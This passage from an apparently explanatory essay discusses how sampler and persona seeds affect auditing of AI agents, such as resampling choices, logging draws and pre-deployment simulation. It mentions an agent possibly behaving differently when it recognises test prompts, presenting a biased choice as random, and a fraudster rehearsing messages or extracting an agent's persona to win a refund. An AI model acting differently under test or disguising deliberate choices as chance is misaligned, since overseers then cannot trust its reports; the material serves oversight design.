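Conditioning seeds make resampling harder to interpret. If the agent decodes greedily and the arithmetic is exact, redrawing step 20 with the same persona always gives the same action. Changing the persona at step 20 doesn't solve this, because the agent might never have taken the first 19 steps under the new persona. The experiments with inserted sentences suggest that this mismatch could distort the result. The overseer therefore has to rerun the whole task with other personas, which gives an estimate of how often the agent fails but doesn't show where a particular run went wrong.

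### Seeds that the model can read

A model never sees its sampler seed, so tests with seeds 1 to 1,000 are a fair guide to its behavior with seed 50,000. In the flight-delay experiments, the seed was a label that no part of the program read. A model does read a conditioning seed, so tests cover real use only if the test seeds come from the same distribution as the seeds in real use. Suppose a developer tests ten personas without a failure, then adds an eleventh that causes a wrong refund in half its runs. If the software picks each persona equally often, about 4.5 percent of all runs will fail.

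There is good evidence, including the refusal rates in the earlier section, that personas can change what a model does. The evidence that meaningless strings can do so is indirect. Rabanser and colleagues reworded instructions without changing their meaning, and many models did worse. A random string might have a similar effect, although adding one doesn't reword the instructions.

OpenAI's method for predicting misbehaviour before a release follows the same principle. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes cutting real conversations off at a certain point and having the new model write the next reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the company used about 1.3 million conversations to test four models. OpenAI reports that models don't seem able to tell these simulated conversations from real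 ones.

By the same reasoning, a program should draw its test seeds with the same code it uses for customers. If every test prompt contained the words "test seed", the model could learn to behave differently when they appear. OpenAI considers targeted tests better for rare but severe failures, so a tester should also try the personas that seem most likely to cause trouble.

Another concern with randomness that the model generates itself is that a single transcript can't show whether a choice was fair. Suppose the refund agent must choose one customer in ten for a fraud check, and it writes that it picked Mr Osei at random. It may have chosen fairly, or his name may have influenced it. The dice experiments showed that models choose unevenly from their own lists. Macar and colleagues found that a hint can steer a model's answer through many small changes in its reasoning without the model ever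 mentioning the hint. We can infer from such results that a model might present a deliberate choice as chance, but these experiments did not observe this.

An overseer can test the claim by redrawing the choice. In 1,000 redraws of the same case, a fair one-in-ten selection would pick Mr Osei about 100 times, give or take 19, so 160 would be strong evidence of bias. Checking only the overall rate isn't enough, because an agent that gives half its customers a 15 percent chance of being picked and the other half a 5 percent chance still averages 10 percent.

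Having the surrounding software make the draw and log it is simpler. If the model then checks a different customer, the log shows the mismatch. As with committed seeds, the software must fix the list of customers before the draw and log every draw, including any that the model asks to repeat.

Predictability helps both the reviewer overseeing an agent and a fraudster trying to fool it. If a greedy agent has one persona per run, a reviewer can draw the persona in advance, rehearse the task on a frozen copy of the database, and approve or reject what the agent does. This works only if the model's arithmetic is repeatable and the real database still matches the copy. A fraudster who knows the persona and can run the same model can also rehearse, trying different messages until one produces a refund. With fresh sampling noise at every step, a message that worked in 30 percent of rehearsals would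 also work about 30 percent of the time on the real agent, so the noise makes any single attempt less certain but doesn't make the agent harder to fool on average.

The evidence for this concern comes from games. Programs that could predict a model's moves beat it at rock-paper-scissors. In Gerson and Aditya's experiment, a summary of o3's reasoning included the idea that the opponent might be deterministic and that o3 could copy the opponent's method. Applying this evidence to refund fraud is reasoning by analogy. Drawing the persona shortly before the run and showing it only to the reviewer would keep most of the benefit. But the persona is part of the prompt, so anyone who can get the agent to reveal its instructions may learn it too.
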